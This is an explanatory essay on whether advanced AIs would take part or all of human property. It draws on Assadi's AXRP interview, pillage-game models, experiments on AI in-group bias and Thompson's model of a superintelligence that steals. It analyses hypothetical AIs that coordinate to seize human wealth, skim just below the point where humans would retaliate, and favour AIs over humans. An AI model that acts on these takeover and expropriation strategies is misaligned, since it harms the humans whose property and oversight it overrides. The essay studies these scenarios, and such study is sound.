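# Partial expropriation: could humans keep some of their property under advanced AI?

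## What would it mean for AIs to take only part of what humans own?

Partial expropriation, in the debate about advanced AI, is the outcome in which AIs take some of what humans own and leave the rest. The worry is that if AIs come to do nearly all productive work, humans may have to live off what they own, and the AIs may be strong enough to take it. Most discussion is about whether AIs would take everything or nothing, which is a bit strange, because conquerors and governments have often taken only part.

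### Owning things, and living off them

Lawyers and philosophers more often describe ownership as a set of claims against other people than as a tie between a person and a thing. The owner of a house may live in it, rent it out or sell it, and everyone else has a duty to stay out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* explains that, on this view, property is a bundle of rights, and the law can add sticks to the bundle or remove them. In 1961 the legal scholar A. M. Honoré listed eleven standard sticks. They include the right to use a thing, the right to the income from it and, most relevant here, the right to security, an immunity against other people taking the thing.

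Thinking of property as a bundle of separate rights makes it easier to describe partial losses. A shareholder might keep the dividends but lose the right to sell, or a landowner might keep the title but lose most of the rent. Some theorists resist the bundle picture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004), partly because they think it hides how much property matters to a free society.

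Someone also has to enforce the claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jennifer, who owns a steel factory. If her workers occupy it, she can call the police to remove them, without having to do it or even pay for it herself. If AIs did most of the work, they would presumably also do most of the policing and judging, and keep the land registers. Human owners would then depend on AIs to enforce their claims against AIs.

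A rentier, such as an heir with a large portfolio, lives off property and does no work that others need. Most people today live mainly on wages, so they can go on earning if they lose their savings. Once AIs do the same work better and more cheaply, wages may shrink to very little, and people would then depend on property for nearly all their income, as rentiers do. If they lost a tenth of that property, they could not earn it back by working or threaten to strike.

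In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 episode of the interview podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan sketched a world of this kind. It is around 2100, AIs do all the work, and humans own some land or companies and live off the proceeds. His guest, Guive Assadi, who is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, agreed with the sketch. On his reading, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect AIs to keep hiring humans for jobs like maintaining data centres, whereas Assadi does not assume that AIs will want to hire humans for anything. His case is harder because people who live only off their property have little else to bargain with.

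The question concerns dominant AIs, meaning those that do most productive work and could defeat humans in a conflict. AIs that did all the work but could not defeat humans would be in the position of many human workers in history. AIs that could defeat humans but still needed their labour would have an obvious reason to treat human workers with some care.

### What counts as expropriation

Expropriation here means taking property without the owner's consent and without full payment, by force or by changing the law. Lawyers also use the word when the owner is fully paid. UNCTAD's *Expropriation* (2012), a guide to investment treaties from the United Nations' trade and development body, explains that states may lawfully expropriate for a public purpose, without discrimination, under due process and with compensation. In the lawyers' sense, a state expropriates a farmer even if it pays the full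 market price for a field it takes to build a highway. But the farmer is no poorer, so the narrower sense fits better when the question is what humans would have left.

Total expropriation leaves humans, as a group, with no secure property. Partial expropriation, which some sources call non-total expropriation, leaves them a recognised remainder, meaning property that the AIs treat as belonging to humans. A few belongings that the AIs had not yet collected would not count. Because the definitions apply to humans as a group, they don't specify how losses are distributed. AIs could take 10% of human property by taking a tenth from everyone or by taking everything from some people and nothing from the rest, and both would be partial expropriation, although people would experience them very differently.

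Investment lawyers use "partial expropriation" more narrowly, to mean the taking of one part of a business. UNCTAD gives the example of a shipping company with 30 vessels. If a state seizes one ship outright, that is an expropriation. If it bans a polluting type of vessel and so idles five of the 30, a tribunal may have to weigh the loss against the value of the whole company, and five ships may well be too few. Indirect expropriation, where the owner keeps the legal title but loses the value or the control, requires a total or near-total loss. Although tribunals differ on when to look at a single asset and when to look at the whole firm, the doctrine protects owners fairly well against open seizure and against rules that wipe them out. It protects them much less well against the partial losses at issue here, such as a rule that cuts the value of everything they own by a tenth.

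### From a tax to total seizure

Possible takings vary in severity. An ordinary tax is at the mild end, since it recurs every year, falls on a broad class of people and pays for things they use. A more severe kind is the coerced sale, in which the owner gets something in return but cannot really refuse. Assadi gave Filan the example of Thomas Jefferson's policy toward American Indians, though he warned that he is no expert on the period. The United States would offer a tribe ploughs or training in modern farming in exchange for most of its land, and would then recognise the tribe's borders around the rest.

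A one-off levy on wealth goes further, such as the 5% tax on the net worth of the state's billionaires that Californians voted on in November 2026. Seizing most assets goes further still, as when the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all of Russia's land and factories after 1917. The most extreme case is seizing everything. The nearest example that Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, finds plausible as a rational policy is the British colonisation of Tasmania.

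The scale is a little inconsistent, because its milder steps depend more on the terms of the taking than on its size. Jefferson's plan, as Assadi describes it, assumed that a tribe with modern farms might need only 10% of its land, so this "sale" would have transferred far more property than the Californian levy. If the ploughs were worth less than the land, it was also an expropriation, since the tribe neither freely agreed nor got full payment.

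The main dispute is over taxes and levies. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. The legal scholar Eric Kades points out that the clause cannot cover all taxes, because the government would have to return whatever it collected. But he also borrows an example from Calvin Massey of a tax the clause surely must cover, a 100% income tax on Bill Gates alone. If that tax is a taking, whether other taxes are takings is "a matter of degree".

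The law professor Philip Hamburger, quoted in Power Line's *Not a tax, a taking* (2026), thinks taxes are furthest from takings when they are prospective, recur, and spread their burden equally or in proportion. He called the Californian levy an uncompensated taking because it would have been a retroactive, one-time charge on billionaires alone. Galle, Gamage and Shanske (2025), in *Correcting the Record*, answered legal objections to the measure, under which billionaires could have paid in five yearly instalments of 1% plus a small deferral charge. Payments spread out this way look much more like an ordinary tax, even though the debt arises all at once. Voters rejected the levy (ABC News, *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires*, 2026) and passed a measure that makes such taxes much harder to enact (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major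 setback*, 2026).

Whether a measure counts as expropriation can depend as much on its purpose as on its form. Russia brought down the oil company Yukos with tax reassessments, fines and the forced sale of its main production unit. An arbitral tribunal held that these and other measures amounted to indirect expropriation, according to IISD, a research institute. Mondaq's *Historic Award in the Yukos Majority Shareholders Arbitration* quotes the tribunal's 2014 award, which found that Russia's main aim was "not to collect taxes but rather to bankrupt Yukos and appropriate its assets".

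The legal dispute rests on a philosophical one about whether people own anything before the law says so. Lockeans, who follow John Locke in thinking that they do, regard taxation as an infringement of property, though perhaps sometimes a permissible one. Murphy and Nagel, in *The Myth of Ownership*, reply that taxation does not take what people already own, because tax law helps determine who owns what. *Taxation and the Moral Authority of Conventions* defends a middle position, that property depends largely on convention but the moral reasons for having the convention set a standard for what owners should get. On this view, excessive taxation infringes owners' entitlements.

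The Murphy and Nagel view is harder to accept if dominant AIs write the tax code. They could tax humans at 90% and say, correctly on that view, that they had taken nothing humans owned. Murphy and Nagel would presumably answer that the whole system was unjust. That is a fair answer, but it drops the complaint that the AIs took humans' property. Hamburger's tests and the Yukos finding seem more useful for distinguishing taxes from expropriations. A yearly charge that AIs and humans pay alike looks like a tax, while a single charge on humans alone, intended to acquire their assets, is an expropriation whatever it is called.

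Many cases would fall between those two. Lawful erosion is the decline of human wealth through taxes, prices, dilution or new laws, without open seizure. Some of it would be expropriation in small steps, which investment lawyers call creeping expropriation, but some would involve no taking, such as a fall in the price of the assets humans happen to hold.

### The 10% question

A loss of property can also mean a fall in either the human share, which is the fraction of all wealth that humans own, or the human level, which is what their wealth can buy. If the share drops from 100% to 10% while total wealth grows twentyfold and prices stay steady, the level doubles.

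Late in the interview, Filan observed that even Jefferson's plan took a good part of what the tribes had, and that countries have often expropriated one another without taking everything. Filan added that this was presumably sometimes rational in a narrow sense. Assadi agreed and said he thought Jefferson's policy was economically rational, though he was not calling it just. Filan then asked whether Assadi expected no human extinction but "a war that wipes out 10% of our property or something".

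Assadi answered that such a war is a lot more likely if humans don't give AIs property. Unless nobody ever builds AIs, he expects them to control most property in the future more or less whatever humans do, because they will be better workers, earn higher wages and invest the money. In that world, he said, humans have no reason to fight them. If humans fight anyway, or deny AIs all rights, there may eventually be a war, and humans might "end up like the Cherokees or something". In that case, he said, there would be some kind of rectification of property in which humans got less than they were supposed to, but still got something.

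Filan objected that the AIs might start it themselves, because they wanted human property or just felt like it. Assadi accepted this and added that AIs might develop nationalist ideologies. He pictures a future of many polities with different mixes of humans and AIs, where wars and revolutions continue and some people lose their property. He considers this quite different from the usual picture of AI risk.

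Assadi takes partial expropriation seriously but puts no number on it, though he guesses that the chance of extinction or enslavement is 5 to 10% if humans follow his advice and perhaps double that if they don't. The Cherokee comparison suggests a loss far greater than 10%, since by Assadi's own account the Jackson administration stripped the Cherokees of their lands and sent them to Oklahoma. Most of the change he predicts does not involve expropriation. If AIs come to own most things by earning and saving, the human share of property will collapse without anyone taking anything, and the total amount humans own might well rise.

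His phrase "whatever humans do" is harder to accept. An AI can save its wages only if it can legally have wages, and it can't yet. As of December 2026, AIs do a growing share of the world's work, but the law still treats them as the property of people and companies. Salib and Goldstein want to change this by letting AIs make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits.

Whether dominant AIs would stop partway depends on how many AIs hold power, whether humans are still useful, and how much harm the AIs would suffer in taking the property. Assadi concedes that a single AI able to manage by itself would have no instrumental reason not to steal everything, while many AIs might spare human property because each fears that the precedent could later be used against it (the next-in-line argument). People who produce something are worth more to a ruler when they have a reason to keep producing. Assadi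 reminded Filan that weaker groups often do a lot of damage before they lose, as insurgencies show, though Filan thought AIs might simply be much better at security.

The last question is whether a limit on taking can hold. AIs that took 10% and promised to stop would face a commitment problem, because a strong party cannot easily bind itself to keep a promise once it would gain from breaking it. Filan worried about a similar problem, that property rights are hard to restore once someone has violated them. A limit might survive if it were a focal point, a boundary that everyone converges on because each expects the others to. "Take nothing" and "take everything" are obvious candidates. It is much less clear why anyone would converge on 10% rather than 15%.

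## Would AIs spare human property for fear of being next?

The next-in-line argument is that AIs would spare human property because they fear that taking it would set a precedent for taking theirs. It doesn't assume that AIs like humans, want to hire them or worry about losing a war to them, so if it is right, even people who have nothing to offer would be protected. Most doubts about it concern whether an AI that watched humans lose their property would expect the same treatment.

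### Alaska and the three tiers

Assadi thinks property rules solve coordination problems. If nobody owned houses, he said on AXRP, he would have to go door to door every day looking for an empty one. Ownership also gives people a reason to work, since someone who keeps a restaurant's profits will try harder to make it good than someone on a fixed salary.

Assadi then asks why the rest of America doesn't expropriate Alaska. The state's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would easily win any civil war that followed. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the bigger reason is that a total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere else. Owners in Ohio would wonder whether they were next. People who expected to lose their businesses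 wouldn't bother to run them well, so there would be less for anyone to buy. The gain would also be smaller than it sounds, at about $3,000 for each person in the other states.

To apply this to AIs, Assadi described a world with humans at the bottom, then weak "A" AIs, middling "B" AIs and very capable "C" AIs, with the work divided among the three kinds. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

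1. The C AIs could seize everything humans own.
2. If they did, everyone would see that owners can lose their property once they are too weak or too useless to keep it.
3. The A AIs are the next weakest, and may one day be as obsolete as the humans, so they would expect to follow.
4. They would invest less, demand higher pay, strike or fight.
5. All this would cost the C AIs more than human property is worth to them, so they leave it alone.

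The argument can work even if the C AIs don't fear for themselves. Assadi told Filan that a group of AIs safe from everyone else might still worry about the AIs it employs or trades with. But there must be other AIs to worry about, so this concern would not restrain a single AI without rivals.

Filan was not convinced by the comparison with Alaska. Americans in other states are in much the same position as Alaskans, and Alaskans own guns, would put up a fight, and do useful work. Filan said that none of these reasons for respecting property seems to extend to humans in a world where AIs are far smarter than them and do everything that matters.

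### What War Communism can show

Assadi cites War Communism, the Bolsheviks' economic policy from 1918 to 1921, as evidence that mass expropriation is ruinous. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops, eliminated private trade and promised measures that would lead to the abolition of money. Trotsky later recalled Lenin predicting that socialism would rule within half a year. Assadi said on AXRP that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and Petrograd (now St Petersburg) lost almost 60% of their people. He called it maybe the greatest economic catastrophe in Russian history.

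Some of this would have happened anyway. As Assadi notes, Russia had just fought the First World War and was in the middle of a civil war. Armies took men and horses, and front lines cut the northern cities off from southern coal and grain. Factories without coal would have stopped no matter who owned them. The figures measure the combined effect of war and expropriation, so they are at best an upper limit on the damage from expropriation. The recovery doesn't separate the two causes either, because production picked up after Lenin let private trade resume in 1921, when most of the fighting was also over.

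Still, the effect on incentives was surely real. A peasant who expects soldiers to take any grain the family doesn't eat has little reason to sow more. But this effect depended on the peasants being producers. If AIs took the dividends of people who do no work, production would fall only if the AIs doing the work decided that their own property was at risk.

Lenin's retreat fits poorly with Assadi's argument. It gave peasants and small traders some security again, but the state kept the large factories, and most of their former owners never got them back. Peasants and traders went back to work even though they had watched a whole class lose everything. They seem to have cared mainly about whether they could keep their own grain and takings.

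### Three owners and no police

Economists have built models of property without law, and in some of them the fear of being next protects the weak. *Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) introduced "pillage games", in which any coalition can rob any less powerful coalition, at no cost and with certainty. In one version, a coalition's power is its total wealth. Robbery therefore makes the robber stronger, which gives everyone else a reason to care about it.

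In a simple case of the next-in-line argument, one owner holds half of all wealth and two others hold a quarter each. The big owner is stronger than either small one and could rob one of them. It would then hold three quarters, and nothing could stop it from robbing the other. The second small owner foresees this, so it joins the victim. Together they hold half, which only matches the robber's share, and the robbery fails because a robber has to be strictly stronger.

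With holdings of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the deterrent fails. The two small owners still have reason to help each other, since each fears being next, but together they hold only 0.4, which is too little to stop the big owner from taking everything.

*Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung 2008) restates the general result that a division of wealth is stable only if everyone holds either nothing or one of the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the total. If owners consider only the immediate robbery and not what might follow, the only stable divisions are those in which one owner has everything or two owners have half each.

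If the third owner is humanity, with a share of 0.2, and two AIs hold 0.4 each, the AIs can take 0.1 apiece and end up with half each. Neither can rob the other afterwards, so neither had anything to fear from robbing the humans. The small owner in the earlier example was protected because robbing it would have upset the balance between the other two. AIs can avoid that problem by splitting the proceeds evenly.

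The human share of property would also have to stay at one of those fractions. If AIs earn and save more than humans do, as Assadi expects, the human share will fall steadily and will nearly always lie between them. This conclusion is probably too pessimistic, because robbery in the model uses up no resources. If fighting destroyed some of the loot, owners would tolerate small imbalances and more divisions of property would be safe.

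It is also strange to assume that wealth is power when thinking about rentiers. In *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023) define each party's power as its wealth plus a strength of its own. They find that with three parties, any division that leaves all three with something is open to immediate attack. Even when the parties look ahead, such divisions are stable only in special cases, and often no stable set of divisions exists. Humans facing dominant AIs would have plenty of wealth, at least at first, but very little strength of their own.

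A 2008 model by the economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin treats power as fixed. As *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) explains it, the members of a junta share the spoils in proportion to their power, any coalition is certain to be able to eliminate a weaker one, and no one can promise not to turn on an ally later. If three members have powers of 2, 3 and 4, any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two could then eliminate the weaker. The weaker one can't trust its partner not to do this, so it refuses to join, and all three survive.

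If a fourth member with no power were added, nothing would protect it. The other three could drop it and still have powers of 2, 3 and 4, the same arrangement that was stable before. In the original model, a member with no power gets none of the spoils, so the others would have nothing to take. Humans, however, would have property but no power, and the three strong members could divide that property without making any of themselves less safe.

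A little power can matter a great deal, though. Polborn and Polborn give the example of a junta whose members have powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The two middle members need the weakest, because without it the strongest would outweigh them by 20 to 18 and could eliminate them both. Dominant AIs could by definition defeat humans, but humans could still have some power. If rival groups of AIs were closely matched, humans might be worth keeping as a counterweight. They would be safe only as long as the balance of power made them useful.

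Polborn and Polborn then drop the assumption that the stronger side always wins, which weakens the protection further. Each side's chance of winning now depends on its power raised to some exponent. If the exponent is 2, a member with 60% of the power beats one with 40% about 69% of the time. The stronger member gets 60% of the spoils by keeping the peace and an expected 69% by fighting, so it fights. Two-member juntas are unstable for every exponent except 1, and for most exponents every division of power among three members is unstable too.

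They also find that a middle-ranking member can sometimes force the weakest into a war. The weakest would rather have peace, but once the middle member has attacked the strongest, the weakest joins the attack to avoid facing the strongest alone later. This weakens the fourth step of Assadi's argument, because a weak AI might prefer that humans keep their property and still side with the AIs taking it once they had started.

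Nobody in these models stops investing when property becomes insecure, so they leave out most of what Assadi cares about. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) adds production. It concludes that the balance of power is typically too delicate to support every efficient division of wealth, but that a broader notion of stability, the "legitimate set", can support them all for many ways of measuring power. If so, secure property requires more than a balance of power, which fits Assadi's view that it is a focal point, sustained by what everyone expects. But AIs could just as well converge on expectations that leave humans out.

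### Useless, or human

Filan objected to the third step, arguing that the C AIs could draw a line between the useful and the useless. They could cut out humans, who do nothing, and keep the A AIs, which do something, even if less than the others. Filan said this seemed like "not crazy reasoning".

Assadi answered that the A AIs won't be useful forever. Better AIs will replace them, and they will then own property and do no work, like the humans. A norm that the useless lose everything is bad for anyone who plans to retire. Human pensions depend on something similar, since young workers could vote to confiscate the savings of the old but expect to be old themselves. Assadi added that AIs might want to retire too, though he didn't want to rest the argument on that.

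Assadi also anticipated the objection that AIs could avoid obsolescence through upgrades, and asked why humans couldn't then keep upgrading too. Filan thought upgrading humans would be harder, because engineers can design AIs to be upgraded and nobody designed the human brain that way. Assadi suggested that even if progress ran out and some AIs were as good as AIs can get, fashions would still change, and the AIs best at making one kind of children's bracelet might lose out to those best at making another.

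Assadi and Filan ended up discussing a harder case, in which top AIs that will never be obsolete make up 60% of the workforce, lesser AIs make up 40%, and humans make up none. The top AIs then have no reason to fear being expropriated next. Assadi replied that the lesser AIs might respond to an expropriation of humans with something like a general strike. Filan pointed out that the top AIs could kill the strikers and run copies of themselves on the strikers' computers, which makes conquest more tempting for them than for humans, who can't fill conquered land with copies of themselves. Assadi thought the lesser AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first, and that an efficient economy might always need small, cheap models for repetitive work. Filan thought it was an open question how easy the computers would be to destroy.

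If Assadi is right about all of this, AIs should not want a rule that takes property from owners who are no longer useful, because most AIs will one day be in that position. But they could instead adopt a rule that takes property only from humans. That rule would protect every AI, including obsolete ones with large portfolios, so it would calm the AI owners whose alarm was supposed to protect people.

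Many societies have protected one group's property while denying another group the same protection. Under coverture, the old common-law rule, a married woman's property passed largely into her husband's control. Men had no reason to worry that they would be next, and England and America developed some of the most secure property rights in the world while the rule was in force. American slavery was worse. For generations the law let white people own Black people and take everything they produced, while it vigorously protected white owners' property, including the people they enslaved. There seems to be little evidence that white merchants invested less because they feared enslavement.

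Such lines don't always protect the people on the safe side. Kidnappers sold free Black Americans into slavery, so people near the line had good reason to be afraid. Assadi also brings up Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor who wrote "First they came...". Niemöller at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against people he considered Jews. He became a dissident when the regime began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, some of them in his own congregation. For AIs, the equivalent might be digital copies of human brains, or humans with so many upgrades that nobody could say whether they counted as humans or AIs. Weak AIs that resembled these might fear being next. The C AIs' other trading partners, which bore much less resemblance to these borderline cases, probably would not.

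Assadi argues that a coalition of AIs against humans is not inevitable. Most natural divisions in the world don't lead to war, and wars rarely aim at extermination. He expects AIs to develop gradually, with uneven abilities, and to work alongside humans in mixed organisations for a long time, so the important divisions might be between mixed groups, or later between groups of AIs. But he thinks denying AIs all rights would make the division between AIs and humans more salient, and he cites slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people, such as the killing of the French in Haiti in 1804.

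This is a reasonable reply to the claim that AIs would inevitably unite against humans, but a weaker reply to the claim that they could. Slaveholders fought one another and competed fiercely in business, yet they still agreed on whom the law allowed them to own. AIs would need far less unity to share a rule about humans than to fight a war together.

### Ants, pigs and the ice cream seller

People don't respect the property of animals, and this has not made human property any less secure. The worry is that if AIs come to see humans roughly as humans see animals, fear that their own property will be taken next won't restrain them any more than it restrains people.

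Assadi answers with an argument from the researcher Katja Grace, who thinks people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them. Ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if someone could explain the job and the pay. AIs can talk to humans, so they don't face this obstacle to trade. On AXRP, he extended the argument to mosquitoes, saying people could pay them in fake blood to stop bothering humans.

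Filan found the example of the ants more worrying than reassuring. To a sufficiently advanced AI, humans might be creatures that have only got as far as the joint-stock company and can't understand whatever comes after it. Humans have one great coordination technology that animals lack, and Filan thought it would be a crazy coincidence if there were no others left to find.

Assadi replied by comparing Amazon with a man selling ice cream on the beach. The ice cream seller doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or its software, and might not even after ten years of lessons, but Amazon doesn't expropriate him. Assadi concludes that people can take part in whatever level of commerce they understand, provided everyone started out in the same property system. Humans could go on holding shares and land while AIs did things with each other that no human could follow.

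The comparison leaves out the police. If Amazon sent people to take the ice cream cart, the seller could call on a government stronger than Amazon. The dispute is over whether AI police and courts would take the seller's side. Assadi could say that governments protect small traders partly because large ones want the law to be reliable. That may be true, but the ice cream seller is also a citizen with a vote and sells something people want.

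Filan's best example was pigs. A pig can't understand a company, but it seems to understand "don't kill me", and people kill pigs anyway. By the next-in-line argument, people should worry that AIs will learn from this how to treat weaker beings. Assadi gave three replies. Animals kill each other and sometimes kill people, so they don't respect the norm themselves. Pigs are unusually good food, whereas human bodies contain hardly any of the matter that humans control. Most people have never considered that AIs might one day judge them by their treatment of animals, while AIs will know from the start that stronger AIs are coming.

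The point about reciprocity doesn't quite work, as Filan noticed, because the A AIs are supposed to protect humans out of concern for what stronger AIs might do to the A AIs, so how humans behave shouldn't matter. The point about awareness is better, but there is some evidence against it. People who work on AI risk have thought about these questions, and Filan's impression was that most of them still eat meat, though they are more often vegetarian than the general public.

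Still, the pig case isn't a very fair test. One person who gives up bacon has almost no influence on how future AIs behave, and there is no group between humans and pigs that could go on strike over how humans treat pigs. In Assadi's world, the A AIs would be watching, and the C AIs would need the A AIs' work. The animal comparison does show that people can be comfortable drawing a line at their own species, even when they can imagine a similar line that excludes them.

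### Could AIs trust the line?

A rule that protects the property of AIs but not humans works only to the extent that AIs trust it. Assadi considers such a rule one of three obvious alternatives to the present system, along with property for a single superintelligence and property only for AIs with superhuman skill at coordination. He doubts that AIs will coordinate well enough to make a switch safe, because in bargaining theory even fully rational parties can fail to reach a deal.

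One reason is private information, since an AI may be unable to prove how strong it is without revealing something a rival could exploit. Another is the commitment problem, which would also affect any promise by AIs to spare one another. People sometimes suggest that AIs could solve both problems by showing each other their source code, but Assadi objects that neural networks are opaque, even to themselves, so reading one would reveal little about what it will do.

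He finds "treaty bots" more intriguing. These are AIs that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. But one party might hide a back door in the bot, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect it properly. He also mentions acausal coordination, in which parties cooperate by predicting each other without communicating, but thinks its significance is unclear. On AXRP, he and Filan agreed that detailed simulation would be a real advance, because people could simulate a prospective business partner in a thousand scenarios to check for fraud.

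Assadi is probably right that these problems won't disappear completely, but his argument may fail even if they don't. It works only if AIs trust each other enough to run an economy based on property, but not enough to trust a version of it without humans, which is a fairly narrow range. A treaty bot whose only job is to protect AI owners would make it safer to rob humans, because weaker AIs would have less to fear from the precedent. Any other improvement in AIs' ability to make promises to one another would have the same effect.

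On the other hand, a weak AI would have good reason to distrust a new promise from AIs that had honoured human property for decades and then stopped when it suited them. They might say that this promise is different because it protects only AIs, but they would have an obvious interest in saying so.

### Which side do today's models take?

Experiments on current language models can't settle how dominant AIs would behave, but they can show whether models already treat "AI" and "human" as teams. The results differ, apparently depending on whether the models know who is an AI and who is human.

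Models tend to prefer text written by models when they aren't told who wrote it, a pattern that Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 and called "AI–AI bias". *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed their results by comparing which models had written the texts with which models had chosen them, and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models evaluating résumés preferred those they had written themselves to equivalent ones by humans, even after controlling for quality, and that larger models had a stronger preference. But preferring a certain style of prose is very different from being loyal to other AIs.

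Authorship labels reverse the pattern. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people and 13 AI models to compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4. Each judge saw no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. A human label raised people's preference for a passage by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. In a second study, in which 14 models judged one another's work, the bias towards the human label was 25.8 points. Haverals suggests that the models absorbed a human prejudice against machine-made art and amplified it.

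In the experiment closest to the question of property, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026, *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*) adapted a classic social psychology test in which people favour their own group even when the groups are meaningless. They sorted 64 AI agents into two groups. An agent then chose one of 13 ways to split points between two others, ranging from favouring one recipient to favouring the other, with an even split in the middle. When one recipient came from each group, agents consistently favoured their own group under three different sets of payoffs.

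When the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human, the agents' choices moved back to the middle and no longer showed statistically significant favouritism. But the bias could return when the agents were unsure whether the others were human. The researchers think the models have a general habit of favouring their own group, and that a learned norm of treating humans fairly restrains this habit only when the models believe a human is present.

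These results offer Assadi some support. The agents readily discriminated against other AIs over an arbitrary label, so a weak AI would be right not to assume that all AIs are on the same side. The models also seem, for now, to treat humans as a protected category. But that protection comes from their training, not from fear of being next, so it would last only as long as AIs kept the norm of protecting humans and could tell who was human.

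### A taking with a limit

Nearly all of Assadi's examples are of total or near-total expropriation, such as forty-nine states taking everything Alaskans have or the Bolsheviks taking almost every factory. It is easy to believe that seizures this large would alarm other owners. But if Congress raised taxes on oil production, it would cost Alaskans a good deal more than Vermonters, and hardly anyone in Vermont would start to worry about losing their house.

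A weak AI has to work out what the seizure of human property reveals about the AIs that carried it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it first sees an 80% chance that the strong AIs respect property, a 15% chance that they would rob only humans and a 5% chance that they would rob anyone weaker than themselves. If they then seize everything humans own, the weak AI can rule out the first possibility, and the chance that they would rob anyone weaker rises from 5% to 25%, which might be enough to start a strike.

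Now suppose that they take a tenth of human property instead, once, under a published rule specifying who pays and how much. Strong AIs that generally respect property might do this too, for reasons similar to those governments have for imposing levies. If there is a 50% chance that they would, and the other two kinds certainly would, the weak AI's estimate that it is dealing with general robbers rises only from 5% to about 8%. The weak AI can also see that the rule doesn't apply to AIs. Even if it expected to be next, it would expect to lose only a tenth of its property.

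The pillage model allows something similar. Suppose one AI holds 0.40 of all wealth, a second AI holds 0.25 and humans hold 0.35. The first AI is stronger than the humans and can take 0.10 from them, which leaves holdings of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The second AI loses nothing by this and has no reason to interfere. But if the first AI took any more, the second AI would be next, so it would join the humans. The fear of being next therefore protects only 0.25 of the humans' 0.35. Under the same rules, though, the two AIs could instead take everything from the humans and end up with half each, which would give the first AI the same gain of 0.10.

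A limited taking would still alarm other owners if they doubted the limit, and a first levy might make a second one easier. But AIs that wanted some human property without alarming them would have good reason to publish a rule, apply it only to humans and keep to it for a while. Fear of being next is therefore a better protection against losing everything than against losing a tenth, and it protects humans less as the taking becomes smaller and more orderly.

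## When would taking part pay an AI better than taking everything?

Even an AI that didn't fear being the next to lose its property might leave humans part of theirs, because it would end up with more that way. Farmers who lose the whole harvest every year stop planting, so a robber who plans to come back does better by leaving them some of it. Economists have used this idea to explain why governments exist, and one of them now argues that it would restrain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

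### Bandits who stay

The warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s taxed people heavily and kept much of the money for themselves. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for suppressing bandits and defeated the army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits. Olson (1993) found this puzzling in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, because Feng robbed them continuously, while the roving bandits would soon have left.

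Olson argued that a roving bandit takes everything because anything left behind will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit, who controls all the theft in one territory, will be collecting again next year, so he does better by taking a regular share, letting people keep the rest and protecting them from other thieves. Olson called this an encompassing interest, because the ruler's income depends on what the subjects produce, which gives the ruler a reason not to take too much.

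The ruler's share of the country's income determines when it stops raising taxes. A ruler that collects a third of all income gains by raising taxes until an extra dollar of tax shrinks the country's income by three dollars. At that point, the ruler's third of the lost income cancels out the extra dollar. The ruler therefore ends up collecting as much tax as the country can yield. Olson compared the ruler to a rancher who makes sure the cattle have water.

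A ruling group that also earns money in the market loses more when the economy shrinks, so it takes less. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) proved that a majority with a large enough share of market income would redistribute nothing to itself.

Tyler Cowen was never fully convinced by the stationary bandit theory. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he objected that it treats rulers as something like profit-maximisers, and gave Stalin and Mao as examples of stationary bandits who don't fit. An AI built to pursue a goal efficiently might fit the theory better than they did.

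### Thompson's four cases

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, first circulated a model of this kind in November 2025. Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) presented it as an exception to what it called a failure by people worried about AI doom to produce serious models. The revised version, *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026), models an AI that wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. The AI needs zinc, which humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. Thompson then progressively weakens the humans' position.

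At first, humans can punish theft, perhaps by fining the AI, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. The AI would rather steal than buy, but it would rather buy than be punished for stealing, so it buys if it expects humans to punish theft. Humans will do so only if they would lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it. Thompson concludes that humanity might tolerate some theft by AIs, just as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

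The AI in this game can't choose how much to steal. If it could, it would presumably take slightly less than it would cost humans to respond. So humans might suffer small expropriations even from AIs they can punish.

Thompson then supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that equally strong AIs control neighbouring areas. Humans can move some of their zinc production to a rival that steals less. The AI can now choose skimming, which means taking little enough that humans stay. The result is a "market for theft" in which AIs compete for humans by stealing less from them.

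Whether skimming is worthwhile depends on the AI's patience. Let S be its income in the year it steals everything, s its income in each later year, once some humans have left, and T its income in any year it skims. Thompson assumes that S > T > s, and that even s is better than the profit from honest trade, so the AI never trades. The discount factor δ (delta), which is between 0 and 1, measures how much the AI values next year's income compared with this year's. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values 100 units next year as much as 90 now.

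Skimming forever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Stealing everything is worth S now plus s in every later year, or S + δs/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good when

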